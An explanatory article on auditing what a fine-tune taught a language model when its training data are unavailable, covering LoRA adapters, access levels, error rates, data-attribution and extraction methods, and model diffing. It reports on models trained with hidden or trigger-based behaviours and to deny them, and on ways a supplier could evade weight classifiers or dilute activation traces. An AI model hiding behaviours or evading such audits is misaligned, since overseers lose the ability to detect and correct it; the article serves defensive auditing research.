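# Verifying what fine-tuning taught a model without seeing the training data

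## Fine-tuning, closed data and what a verifier can examine

Fine-tuning trains an existing AI model on additional examples, usually to adapt it to a subject, task or style. Whoever fine-tunes the model knows which examples were used, but most people who later use, host or regulate it do not, so they have to examine the model itself or whatever part of it they can access.

Suppose a developer is building a tool for clinics, and a supplier gives her an adapter, a small file that modifies a large public language model. The supplier says the training set contained only medical questions, but she cannot see it because it contains patients' messages. She can load the adapter, ask about drug doses and get sensible answers. This is some evidence that the set contained medical questions, but almost no evidence that it contained nothing else.

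### What fine-tuning changes

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in matrices. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training measures the error in these predictions with a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the training text. For a single token, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

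Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each batch of examples the training program computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter moved slightly. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. The base model is the model before fine-tuning, and the weight difference is the fine-tuned model's parameters minus the base model's. This difference is the sum of all the steps. The individual steps can't be recovered from the sum alone, which is why estimating the training data from the weights is a separate research problem. Text that the base model already predicts almost perfectly barely changes the parameters. If a dataset barely changed the weights, it may have been small, or it may have taught the model little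 that was new.

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every parameter, so the weight difference is as big as the model. The supplier's adapter is far smaller because it uses low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the base model and trained two thin matrices alongside each weight matrix that they wanted to adapt. If W is the frozen matrix, the adapted one is

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

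W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r, and A is r × k. The rank r is small, and α is a fixed scaling constant. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the full difference would contain 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, A and B together contain 131,072, less than 1% of that. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method cut the file for each fine-tune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

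B starts at zero, so BA is zero before training and everything in it at the end came from the fine-tuning. If the developer also has the right base model, she can run the same question with the adapter off and then on. But a supplier might add (α/r)BA into W and ship only the merged model to make it run faster. She would then have to find the base model elsewhere and subtract its weights from the merged ones herself.

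### Who lacks the data

Her position is common. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.92 million models in August 2025 on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. Only 7.1% declared a training dataset, and 29.6% named a base model. Many of those models have hardly any users. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined only the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads and found a dataset entry for 39.35%. An entry may contain little information, however. Nearly every model in that sample had something in its description field, but only 0.22% had more than placeholder text there.

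The trend is towards less disclosure. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. It also describes a growing layer of intermediaries who fine-tune, compress and repackage other people's models, which puts one more party between the user and the data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists training data among the subjects on which large developers are most opaque.

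Sometimes the training data are unavailable for a legitimate reason. Oracle's *Data Handling in Generative AI* describes a service that fine-tunes models on customers' private files. The files stay in the customer's own storage, and Oracle does not keep them after the training job ends. A provider with this policy cannot consult the files later if someone complains about the model.

A rights holder such as a novelist can compare her own book with anything the model writes, but she has no list of what the developer used. Regulators tend to get involved late. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, work through an imagined incident in which a financial firm's assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and a poisoned fine-tuning set is one possible cause. The model's provider can test for that cause directly. The firm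 has logs and prompts. The regulator sees inputs and outputs, and needs the provider's cooperation to see anything more.

### What each level of access shows

The table gives the access levels in the usual order, starting with the least.

| Access level | What it lets a verifier do |
|---|---|
| Generated text | Ask questions and read the answers, looking for a subject, a behaviour or a copied passage |
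| Token probabilities | Measure how strongly the model expected a given text, token by token |
| Activations | Read the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to an answer |
| Weights | Examine the parameters, compute gradients, train the model further |
| Both checkpoints | Subtract the base model from the fine-tune, and run the same input through each |
| Training records | Read the data, code and logs, and check them against the model |

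Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use the coarser terms that most of the literature has adopted. Black-box access lets a verifier only query the model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as probabilities or activations. White-box access gives full access to the model's internals and allows the verifier to fine-tune it. They count code, documentation and training data separately, as "outside-the-box" access, so a verifier can have the whole model and still lack the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically includes the weights, the training procedure and the source code but not the training data.

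The rows are not strictly ordered. An auditor might obtain the model's loss on each record before and after an update without access to the weights. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) treat this as a separate level between access to only the released model's outputs and full white-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that access is often partial in practice, such as logs without the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model).

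Deeper access also does not always give a better answer. The closest published match to the developer's problem is an experiment in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026). Rane trained 36 adapters for one small model on 18 public datasets from five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. A classifier then had to name the domain of adapters trained on datasets that were not in its own training data, where guessing would score 20%. It scored 42% using summary statistics of the weight differences, 61% using activations and 64% using generated text, with or without token probabilities. It labelled six of the eight medical adapters correctly from outputs, but from activations it labelled four of them as creative writing, probably because both kinds of data are English prose.

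Rane had predicted the reverse order. He thinks the most likely explanation is that the weight statistics recorded the size of the changes but not their direction, so the result may reflect the limits of those statistics more than the limits of weights. With only 18 datasets, the 42% is also within the margin of error of chance.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports a similar pattern in quite different tasks. The study varied access, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's own detector together. For estimating a classifier's unfairness, queries and computing power mattered more than access. For spotting a developer who had swapped a model's real answers for other ones, access to hidden layers was decisive. For detecting lies by language models, the access that mattered was to one hidden layer, and more access did not always help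 with unfamiliar kinds of lie. An auditor who is refused the weights can therefore sometimes compensate with more queries.

That matters in practice because firms do refuse, citing trade secrets and privacy. Even ordinary query access can let outsiders extract training data or copy a model's abilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators can often only query a model and see its outputs, with days rather than weeks to do so. They expect these limits to make evaluators miss some capabilities and overstate others, since there is no time to rerun a doubtful test.

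### Four questions, and why "nothing else" is the hard one

People who ask what a model learned from fine-tuning may want to know any of four things. The first is what subject or behaviour the fine-tuning taught. The second is whether the training set contained a particular text, which membership inference tries to determine. The third is whether unlearning, a procedure meant to remove a given record or a dangerous body of knowledge from the model, has removed it. The fourth is whether the fine-tuning taught anything the supplier did not declare.

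Evidence on one of these seldom applies to another. Rane's classifier predicts only the subject of the training data. Even if it had been right every time, its output was limited to five labels, none of which described an adapter trained on 95% medical questions and 5% something else. The developer could learn that her adapter is medical but learn nothing about the other 5%.

One good finding is enough to support a positive claim about what the training set contained. If the adapter reproduces three pages of a novel that the base model cannot reproduce, the developer knows that the training set held more than medical questions. The comparison with the base model is essential because a medical adapter that writes decent poetry may have kept an ability the base model already had.

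The claim that fine-tuning taught a model nothing else covers every possible input, and nobody can try them all. A verifier can only search, and the search may miss something. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, built fine-tuned models that show how easily this happens. One brings up American professional basketball whenever a message opens with a code number starting with 432, and otherwise answers like any assistant. An AI judge scored guesses at the hidden topics of such models on a five-point scale, and guesses based on twenty ordinary chat questions averaged 1.38.

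Researchers planted the behaviour in test models like these, so they can score an audit method against the truth. The largest such exercise for hidden behaviours, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), gives an estimate of how often an audit misses them. It used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and then trained not to admit to it. An AI agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised that to 58%. Tools that read or altered activations did worse than the best tool. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is no longer a strong model, and a better one might find more. However, the agent's task was made easier by allowing ten guesses and by giving every model a hidden behaviour.

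Suppose that one in ten adapters from suppliers like the developer's conceals something, and that she has a search which finds 58% of concealed behaviours and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 adapters, the search passes all 900 clean ones and misses 42 of the 100 that conceal something. Of the 942 that pass, 4.5% still hide something, so the search roughly halves her risk, which was 10%.

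The AuditBench results suggest that a search method tends to miss the same kinds of behaviour each time it is run. With ordinary chat, the agent found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. Repeating the search five times would therefore probably leave more than the roughly 1% of hidden behaviours that would be missed if the runs were independent. Benchmarks also cannot measure the miss rate for a behaviour that nobody thought to plant.

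### Error rates and rare cases

Many tests in this field give each record or model a score. The verifier picks a threshold to turn the score into a yes or no, and a yes can be wrong. The true positive rate is the share of true cases that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of false cases that do. Precision is the share of cases scoring above the threshold that are true.

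Researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), a single figure that does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the test scores a random true case above a random false one, so perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. An AUC near 0.5 means that this particular score could not separate the two groups, though a better one might.

AUC takes no account of how rare the true cases are, and precision depends on it heavily. If π is the fraction of records that are true cases, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

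precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a publisher tests 10,100 of its articles, 100 of which were used in a fine-tune. The test detects 60% of the articles that were used and has a false positive rate of 1%, so it correctly flags 60 articles and wrongly flags 100 of the other 10,000. Only 60 of the 160 flagged articles, or 37.5%, were used. On a benchmark in which half the records were used, 98% of the same test's flags would be correct.

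Gulati and Wunder found the same effect with much stronger detectors. Their two best detectors for telling deleted records from retained ones had AUCs above 0.99. But with one deleted record for every hundred retained, the detectors' projected precision fell to between 0.365 and 0.793, depending on the model, the data and the training run.

The solution is a lower false positive rate. At 0.1%, 86% of the publisher's accusations would be correct. But the publisher has to establish that rate on articles it knows the fine-tune did not use, and it may have few of them. Testing 300 such articles with no false alarms is not enough to establish a rate of 0.1%. When a test produces no false alarms, Gulati and Wunder assume one in the number tested. Here that gives a rate of 0.33%, at which only 64% of the accusations would be correct.

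## Estimating the training data from the weights

Working back from the weight difference to the training examples is hard because the difference does not reveal the individual training steps. Most research on the link between data and weights addresses an easier problem, data attribution, in which the researcher has the training set and wants to know which parts of it mattered. Some data attribution tools can also be used when the training data is unavailable.

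### Attribution scores examples that someone already has

The direct way to measure what one example contributed is to remove it, train again and compare the two models. That takes a full training run per example. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training example z and an output of interest z′, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the score as

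I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

If the two gradients point the same way, a training step that lowers the loss on z also lowers it on z′, and the score is high. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Its inverse gives more weight to directions where the loss is nearly flat, because the parameters can move further there. The derivation assumes that training stopped at a minimum of the loss, which neural networks seldom reach. For a language model, H is too large to invert, so practical methods approximate it, or drop it and compare the gradients directly.

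The formula gives a score for any text, whether or not the model trained on it. A novelist could score a page of her book, but a high score would mean only that training on the page would have helped with some output. It wouldn't show that the model was trained on it. The developer with the medical adapter can't do even this, because she has no candidate text to score.

More accurate methods need more access to the training run, which an outsider lacks. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, predict the effect of removing training data almost perfectly. But *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that their method has to differentiate backwards through the whole training run for every prediction it explains. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) covers the case where one party trains the model and another does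 the attribution without the training algorithm or intermediate checkpoints. The second party still needs examples to score.

Attribution often misses the right documents even when they are on the list. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. When a single document stated each fact, a popular method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. When 50 differently worded documents did, it found fewer than 10%. Keyword search did well throughout, although the invented names made the documents easy to match.

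Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss. The gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model now gives to that token. At p = 0.99 this factor is only 0.01, so the tokens the model learned best contribute least. The usual methods also average over the whole document, which dilutes the signal from the few tokens that state the fact. The share of documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points when Yu and colleagues removed the factor and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens.

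That repair helps someone who has the documents and wants to know which of them taught a behaviour, but the score is still not a test of what a document contains. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small models with and without the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical construction, then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or construction. Attribution also can't settle a dispute over deletion, because it predicts the effect of removing a record and gives no evidence that a supplier has removed it.

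### Searching a public corpus for a substitute

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, get around the missing list by taking candidates from a large public corpus. Their method, SELECT, needs the base model, the fine-tune and some knowledge of the training procedure, such as the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps). It starts from the guess that the first training step on the true data would have pointed roughly towards the final weights. Each public document x therefore gets a score for how far a step on it would move the base model in that direction:

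s(x) = −∇ℓ(x; θ₀) · (θ_f − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the base model, θ_f is the fine-tuned model and ℓ is the loss on one document. The minus sign, which Morris and colleagues omit, is there because a training step goes against the gradient. The public text has no labels for classification tasks, so the fine-tuned model labels it.

Taking the documents with the highest scores works badly because they tend to resemble one another. In a model with two parameters, for example, the weight difference might point along (1, 1). Documents A and B would each move the parameters by (3, 1), and document C by (1, 2). A and B have the highest individual scores, but together they give (6, 2), which is well off the target direction. A and C give (4, 3), which is much closer. SELECT builds its set greedily, adding at each step the document that most improves the running total. The printed objective is a plain sum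 of scores, which would favor A and B, so the procedure makes sense only if it compares the total's direction with that of the weight difference.

Gradients also change during training, and the verifier has no checkpoints from the middle of the run. SELECT makes artificial checkpoints by mixing the base and fine-tuned weights, for instance in a 3:1 ratio, and sums each document's score over all of them. To save compute, it uses only the gradient of the model's last layer and compresses that to 4,096 numbers.

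Morris and colleagues tried this on AG News, a task that sorts news articles into four categories. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 articles, used SELECT to choose 1,000 Wikipedia passages, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on those. The copy reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the true data. Choosing the passages with the highest individual scores gave 48%, worse than random selection. SELECT fell further short of the true data on a task with 14 categories of encyclopedia article (60% against 88%) and on film reviews (64% against 81%).

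The second experiment used ordinary web documents from a collection called MSMARCO and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached a perplexity of 3.3 when trained on random documents, 2.3 on SELECT's and 2.0 on the true data, so SELECT closed about three quarters of the gap. Morris and colleagues also measured how far the chosen documents were in meaning from the true ones. The distance was 1.331 for random documents and 1.329 for SELECT's. In a separate check, replacing all of the selected documents with true ones reduced it to 0.685. SELECT therefore found text that trains a similar model but is hardly closer in meaning to the true data than a random sample is.

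Morris and colleagues think the public corpus was already very similar to the true data, which would leave little room for improvement. The distance should then have been small to begin with, but 1.331 is larger than the 1.11 they report between random Wikipedia passages and AG News. On a smaller Llama model, choosing the documents with the lowest perplexity did nearly as well as SELECT (2.63 against 2.61), so the weight difference added almost nothing there.

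They also mixed the true data into the public corpus, at shares from about 10% to about 90%. Accuracy and distance improved as the share rose, and they conclude that someone might locate leaked training data this way. But selecting documents at random could also produce this improvement, because a random draw contains more true data when the corpus does. They do not report how many of the selected documents were true data, so a rights holder who claims that a selected document was used can't say how often such claims are wrong.

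If the developer ran SELECT on her adapter, she would probably get a set of public medical questions, which would be decent evidence about the subject of the fine-tune. The search could never return the patients' messages, because they are in no public corpus. An undeclared 5% would probably contribute only a small part of the weight difference, so a set chosen to match the overall direction could leave it out entirely.

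### Estimating the proportions of known domains

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, set themselves a narrower task. They assume the verifier knows which domains the training data came from and wants only the share of each. The verifier must also be able to draw labelled examples from the same source as the training data. The method then has three steps:

1. Mix the base model and the fine-tune in different proportions to get 15 artificial checkpoints, much as SELECT does.
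2. At each checkpoint, compute how far a training step on each labelled example would move the model towards the fine-tune, and average the results within each domain. This gives a grid with one row per domain and one column per checkpoint.
3. Convert the grid into shares that add up to 1. A fixed formula can do this, or a small neural network that has learned from other fine-tunes with known shares.

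Huang and colleagues tested it on four datasets, treating each class within a dataset as a domain, such as sports news or two-star reviews. For each dataset, they drew 40 random mixtures and fine-tuned two small models, BERT and GPT-2, on each mixture. The table gives the average gap between a domain's estimated and true shares. The estimates come from the neural network, with whichever way of mixing weights worked better for each model. For each domain, the membership baseline counts the labelled examples that the fine-tuned model predicts much better than the base model does.

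| Dataset (number of domains) | Guessing equal shares | BERT, membership baseline | BERT, WARP | GPT-2, membership baseline | GPT-2, WARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (3) | 0.220 | 0.074 | 0.087 | 0.214 | 0.106 |
| AG News (4) | 0.179 | 0.084 | 0.034 | 0.200 | 0.115 |
| Yelp (5) | 0.149 | 0.064 | 0.023 | 0.091 | 0.129 |
| Yahoo (10) | 0.069 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.064 |
| Average | 0.154 | 0.063 | 0.046 | 0.141 | 0.104 |

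Random guessing has an average error of 0.204. WARP has the lowest average error on both models, but it does worse than the membership baseline in four of the eight comparisons, and with ten domains on GPT-2 it is barely better than guessing equal shares. Huang and colleagues gave the baseline an advantage by setting its threshold to the value that worked best, which a verifier could not do without knowing the answer. They also trained WARP's neural network on 32 fine-tunes with known mixtures of the same data. When the fixed formula replaces the network, WARP's average error rises to 0.086 on BERT, which is worse than the baseline, and 0.127 on GPT-2.

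The estimated shares always add up to 1 across the listed domains, so if the supplier's data included investment advice and the developer had not listed it, WARP would divide its share among the domains she had listed. She could add investment advice because she suspected it, but WARP's average error was 0.046 even on the easier of the two models, which is about the size of the 5% share she is looking for. WARP could be useful for checking a declared recipe, such as half code and half mathematics, if the supplier also provided samples of each.

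### Reading an adapter directly

SELECT and WARP compare the weights with the gradients of real text. Another group of methods trains a classifier on many adapters whose data are known, and then applies it to the weights of a new one. The stored numbers are awkward to use directly. Multiply B by any invertible matrix G, multiply A by the inverse of G, and their product is unchanged, so two adapters that behave identically can have completely different files. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, avoid this by working from the singular value decomposition of the update:

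ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each term responds to one direction in the input (v) and adds one direction to the output (u), with a strength σ. The decomposition depends only on the product BA. Han and colleagues used the decomposition to predict attributes of the training data, with an AUC of 0.90 for image adapters trained on faces and 0.74 for ones trained on birds. The AUC was only 0.61 for language-model adapters trained on texts that express different emotions.

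Rane's weight classifier, which ignored the directions, was 42% accurate, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Whether that difference could be due to chance depends on how the uncertainty is estimated. Rane trained two adapters on each of his 18 datasets, using the same examples both times, so the 36 predictions are not independent. When he repeatedly resampled individual predictions, the 95% interval was 25% to 58%, which excludes chance. When he resampled whole datasets, which keeps each pair of predictions together, it was 19% to 64%, which includes chance. Resampling datasets gives intervals that start at 42% for both activations and generated text, so those two results remain above chance. He later added a third adapter per dataset, trained on a fresh sample of it, and the lower end for weights rose only to 20.3%.

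The weight classifier also failed when the adapters changed size. Rane trained five adapters at rank 64, one per domain, and the classifier labelled all five as medical. If a supplier had claimed that a rank-64 adapter was trained on medical data, a developer checking with this classifier would have seen the claim confirmed whatever the data were. Predictions from generated text did not change with the rank.

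Recognising a specific dataset was much easier than recognising a domain. Given other adapters trained on the same 18 datasets, Rane's classifier matched an adapter to its dataset every time from weights and 94% of the time from generated text, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The result also held for the fresh samples. A rights holder who suspects that a supplier used her dataset might therefore train a few adapters on it and compare them with the supplier's. But Rane used one training recipe throughout. His classifier also has to choose one of the 18 datasets, even for an adapter trained on none of them.

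An adapter's weights can show which training method produced it. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 adapters for one Llama model, some by harmless fine-tuning and others by preference training with the preferences reversed, so that the model learned to favour the worse of two answers. Statistics of the singular values and directions separated the two groups perfectly, and also showed whether the reversed preferences concerned harmlessness or helpfulness. However, the test groups held only two to five adapters each, so the perfect separation is weaker evidence than it seems.

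Paul then applied the same classifier to adapters he had made without gradient descent, by writing directions taken from activations straight into the weights. It rated all of them as less suspicious than every adapter with reversed preferences, giving an AUC of 0.00. Those adapters made the model produce incoherent text, so they may not represent a working attack well. Still, the error rate of this kind of classifier is known only for adapters made the same way as its training examples, and the supplier decides how to make the adapter.

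Weight-only inspection is most urgently needed for image adapters, because some people train them to produce child sexual abuse material and a hosting site cannot lawfully check by generating images. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, tested only harmless stand-ins. Using the leading output direction u₁, they distinguished adapters trained on children's, young people's and adults' faces with an AUC of 0.993, and their classifier made no confident error on 627 adapters for unrelated subjects. They could also detect faces that made up only 5–10% of an adapter's training images, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.88. This resembles the developer's problem of the undeclared 5%, except that the researchers knew what to look for. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, tested real illegal adapters held by authorised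 bodies, with between 18 and 74 for each of three image models. Classifiers that used the raw weights had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.87. Passing random noise through the adapted model and recording its activations, without producing an image, caught every illegal adapter, but on the worst of the three models it also flagged 4.2% of ordinary ones. At that rate, a site that receives 100,000 ordinary adapters a month would get 4,200 false alarms, so a flag could only be a reason to investigate further.

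### Sampling the training data from the model

All of these methods need documents, domains or other adapters to compare the model with. The method in *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) does not need them. The paper studied post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. During post-training, developers usually wrap each conversation in special markers that the model has rarely if ever seen before. Barbero and colleagues gave OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, only the markers that open a user's turn, and it produced a user's question and then an answer. They repeated this a million times and looked for the closest match to each sample among the 939,000 examples in one stage of the model's post-training.

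Many samples were close to real examples without being copies. One reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic problem and its solution, but with different wrong answers. Comparing the two texts character by character gave a similarity of 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9 for memorised text. Comparing numerical representations of their meaning gave 0.986. Barbero and colleagues set the threshold for this second measure at 0.95 after reading examples, and estimate that character matching undercounts memorised text by at least a factor of ten. They also sampled Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, and it reproduced some of its training questions word for word.

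A match in meaning is weaker evidence than a copied page, which is what matters in copyright disputes. Standard arithmetic problems exist in many versions, and Barbero and colleagues found that the model reproduced an example more readily if its earlier training data contained similar ones, so the match may come partly from the base model. The samples still work as a substitute for the real data, as SELECT's documents did. A smaller OLMo model trained on about 930,000 of them came close to one trained on the real data on most benchmarks, though it scored 50% on following instructions, compared with the other model's 66%.

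This is the most promising of these methods for the developer because it can reveal a subject she had not thought of. Unlike most customers of a hosted chatbot, she controls the whole prompt, including the markers. She could draw 1,000 samples with the adapter on and 1,000 with it off, then read the ones that appear only with it on. If samples appeared in proportion to the training data, an undeclared subject that made up 5% of the data would appear about 50 times, while one that made up 0.1% would have a 37% chance of not appearing at all.

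The real miss rate could be much higher, because OLMo reproduced some examples far more readily than others. For the same reason, the developer could conclude little from the absence of a supposedly deleted record in her samples, though a word-for-word copy would give her good reason to think the deletion had failed. Barbero and colleagues could check their matches only because both models' makers had published the training data. The developer would have to judge for herself whether a patient's message in her samples was real or invented.

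## Comparing a model's activations and predictions before and after fine-tuning

Sampling can only reveal what a model is fairly likely to write. Fine-tuning may make a subject slightly more likely everywhere but still too unlikely to appear in a thousand samples. A verifier with both checkpoints can measure that shift directly by running the same text through the base model and the fine-tuned model, then subtracting one model's activations or predictions from the other's. Researchers call this model diffing. The text can be ordinary web pages unrelated to the fine-tuning, so unlike SELECT or WARP, model diffing does not require her to guess at the training data.

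Two recent methods share a test model. A language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as course outlines and workshop brochures from invented cookery schools. The documents recommend baking cakes at 450°F, using butter straight from the freezer, adding a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract, and four other bad practices. Researchers fine-tuned several small models on these documents. The test is whether someone who knows none of this can work it out from the models.

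### Reading the difference in activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their method the Activation Difference Lens. For each of the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts, they take the activation h, a list of numbers, from halfway through each model and average the difference:

δ̄ⱼ = average over texts x of [ h_ft,ⱼ(x) − h_base,ⱼ(x) ]

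Here j is the position in the text, so the result is five vectors. Averaging cancels most of the changes that depend on the particular text. If the cake training adds the same vector c to every activation, plus a change that varies from text to text, the average over 10,000 texts will be close to c.

The vector δ̄ has to be translated into tokens before a reader can interpret it. Patchscope, the better of the two translation methods, gives the model a prompt that repeats arbitrary words ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends with a question mark. It then replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ̄. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to predict a word for whatever the vector represents. For a cake model built on Gemma 3 1B, the top prediction was "Culinary", with a probability of 52%.

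They also steer the model by adding the vector back while it writes, at the highest strength that still gives coherent text. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cake model produced a heading for a cake-baking method. Steered text resembles the training documents in format as well as subject, and a word list cannot show format.

They tested this on 33 models, fine-tuned from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts. Six had learned to give harmful advice in one field and misbehaved more widely as a result (emergent misalignment), six had learned to play a guessing game while hiding a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers (subliminal learning). A grader given the right answer judged 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens relevant to the training.

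A fairer test used an AI agent that did not know the answer. It received the tokens and some steered text, and could ask both models a few questions. Other agents could only chat with the models, asking up to 50 questions. A grader scored each agent's description of the training from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, a description needed only the topic to score a 2, and some of the facts to score higher.

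| Agent | Graded 2 or more | Graded 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the lens, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5 with the lens, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| GPT-5, chat only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Chat (a weaker model) with the lens, 5 questions | 97% | 60% |
| GPT-5 Chat, chat only, 50 questions | 12% | 6% |

Minder and colleagues summarise the GPT-5 results as more than twice as good as the baseline on the broad objective and over 30 times as good on details. The first figure is reasonably reliable, but the second is less so because the baseline scored only 1% on details. With the weaker agent, which they ran only once, the ratio for details was ten.

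The method also works with a poorly chosen base model. In tests on five false facts and two models, the agent did about as well when it compared the fine-tuned model with the raw model from before chat training. That would help the developer if her supplier had shipped a merged model and she could find only an early predecessor of it.

### Why the trace exists and how ordinary text hides it

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training document is about cakes, so the model can lower its loss by expecting cakes all the time, and nothing in the training set penalises it for expecting them in a text about football. To test this, they ran both models on the same text and put the fine-tune's activation back to the base model's value, but only along the direction of δ̄:

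h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

P picks out the part of an activation that lies along δ̄, and I − P keeps the rest. Changing the part along δ̄ raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models. On ordinary text, it lowered the loss in two models and raised it slightly in the third, by about as much as changing unrelated directions did. The direction therefore helps the model on its fine-tuning documents and mostly hurts it on ordinary text, as one would expect from overfitting.

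If that explanation is right, adding ordinary text to the training set should weaken the trace, because training would then penalize the model for expecting cakes in unrelated text. A test of this kept the 40,000 documents and added up to 80,000 web texts. Even 4,000 web texts reduced the trace considerably. With 40,000, no agent averaged above 2, and with 80,000, steering had almost no effect beyond the baseline.

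The models still learned most of what the documents taught. The exception was Llama 3.2 1B, which lost its trace with the first 4,000 web texts but also learned the false facts less thoroughly. A supplier could therefore deliberately defeat this method by adding free web text and training for longer. Suppliers also mix in general data for innocent reasons, such as preserving a model's other abilities.

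Dilution was less effective when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary chat into the training data of the models that gave harmful advice. The trace weakened, but the agent with the lens still beat the best chat-only agent. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model trained to answer questions about activations. That model did about as well as the lens on harmful-advice models whose training data was half ordinary chat.

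### Counting changes in the predictions

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, skip the activations and compare what the two models predict. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. For a token v after a text x, the difference is

Δᵥ(x) = ℓ_ft,ᵥ(x) − ℓ_base,ᵥ(x)

In a cake model built on Qwen3 1.7B, fine-tuning raised the logit of "cake" in 29,862 out of 30,000 places in ordinary web text, by 2.94 on average. A rise of 2.94 makes a token about 19 times as likely relative to one whose logit stayed the same. If "cake" had a one-in-a-million chance of coming next in a text about football, it now has about 19 in a million. Nobody would notice this change by reading samples, but it is easy to measure from the logits.

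The simplest version of the method is a count:

1. Take the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, list the K tokens whose logits rose the most, with K usually set to 100.
3. Count how many of the lists each token appears in, and report the K tokens with the highest counts.

Averaging the logit differences instead gave noisy results or none at all.

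The output still needs interpretation. In one published list for a cake model, the top English tokens are "Technique", "professionalism", "Professional" and "Precision", with "Cocktail" and "Frozen" lower down. None of the English tokens in the top 20 refers to cake or baking. They describe the brochures' style better than their subject, and a verifier might reasonably guess that the training data was about a bartending course.

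Diff Mining needs less access than the lens. It works equally well with log-probabilities, because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from every token at a position, which leaves their order unchanged. The two models must share a tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens. A hosted service that returns only the five most likely tokens would make the comparison much harder, because the two models' lists might barely overlap.

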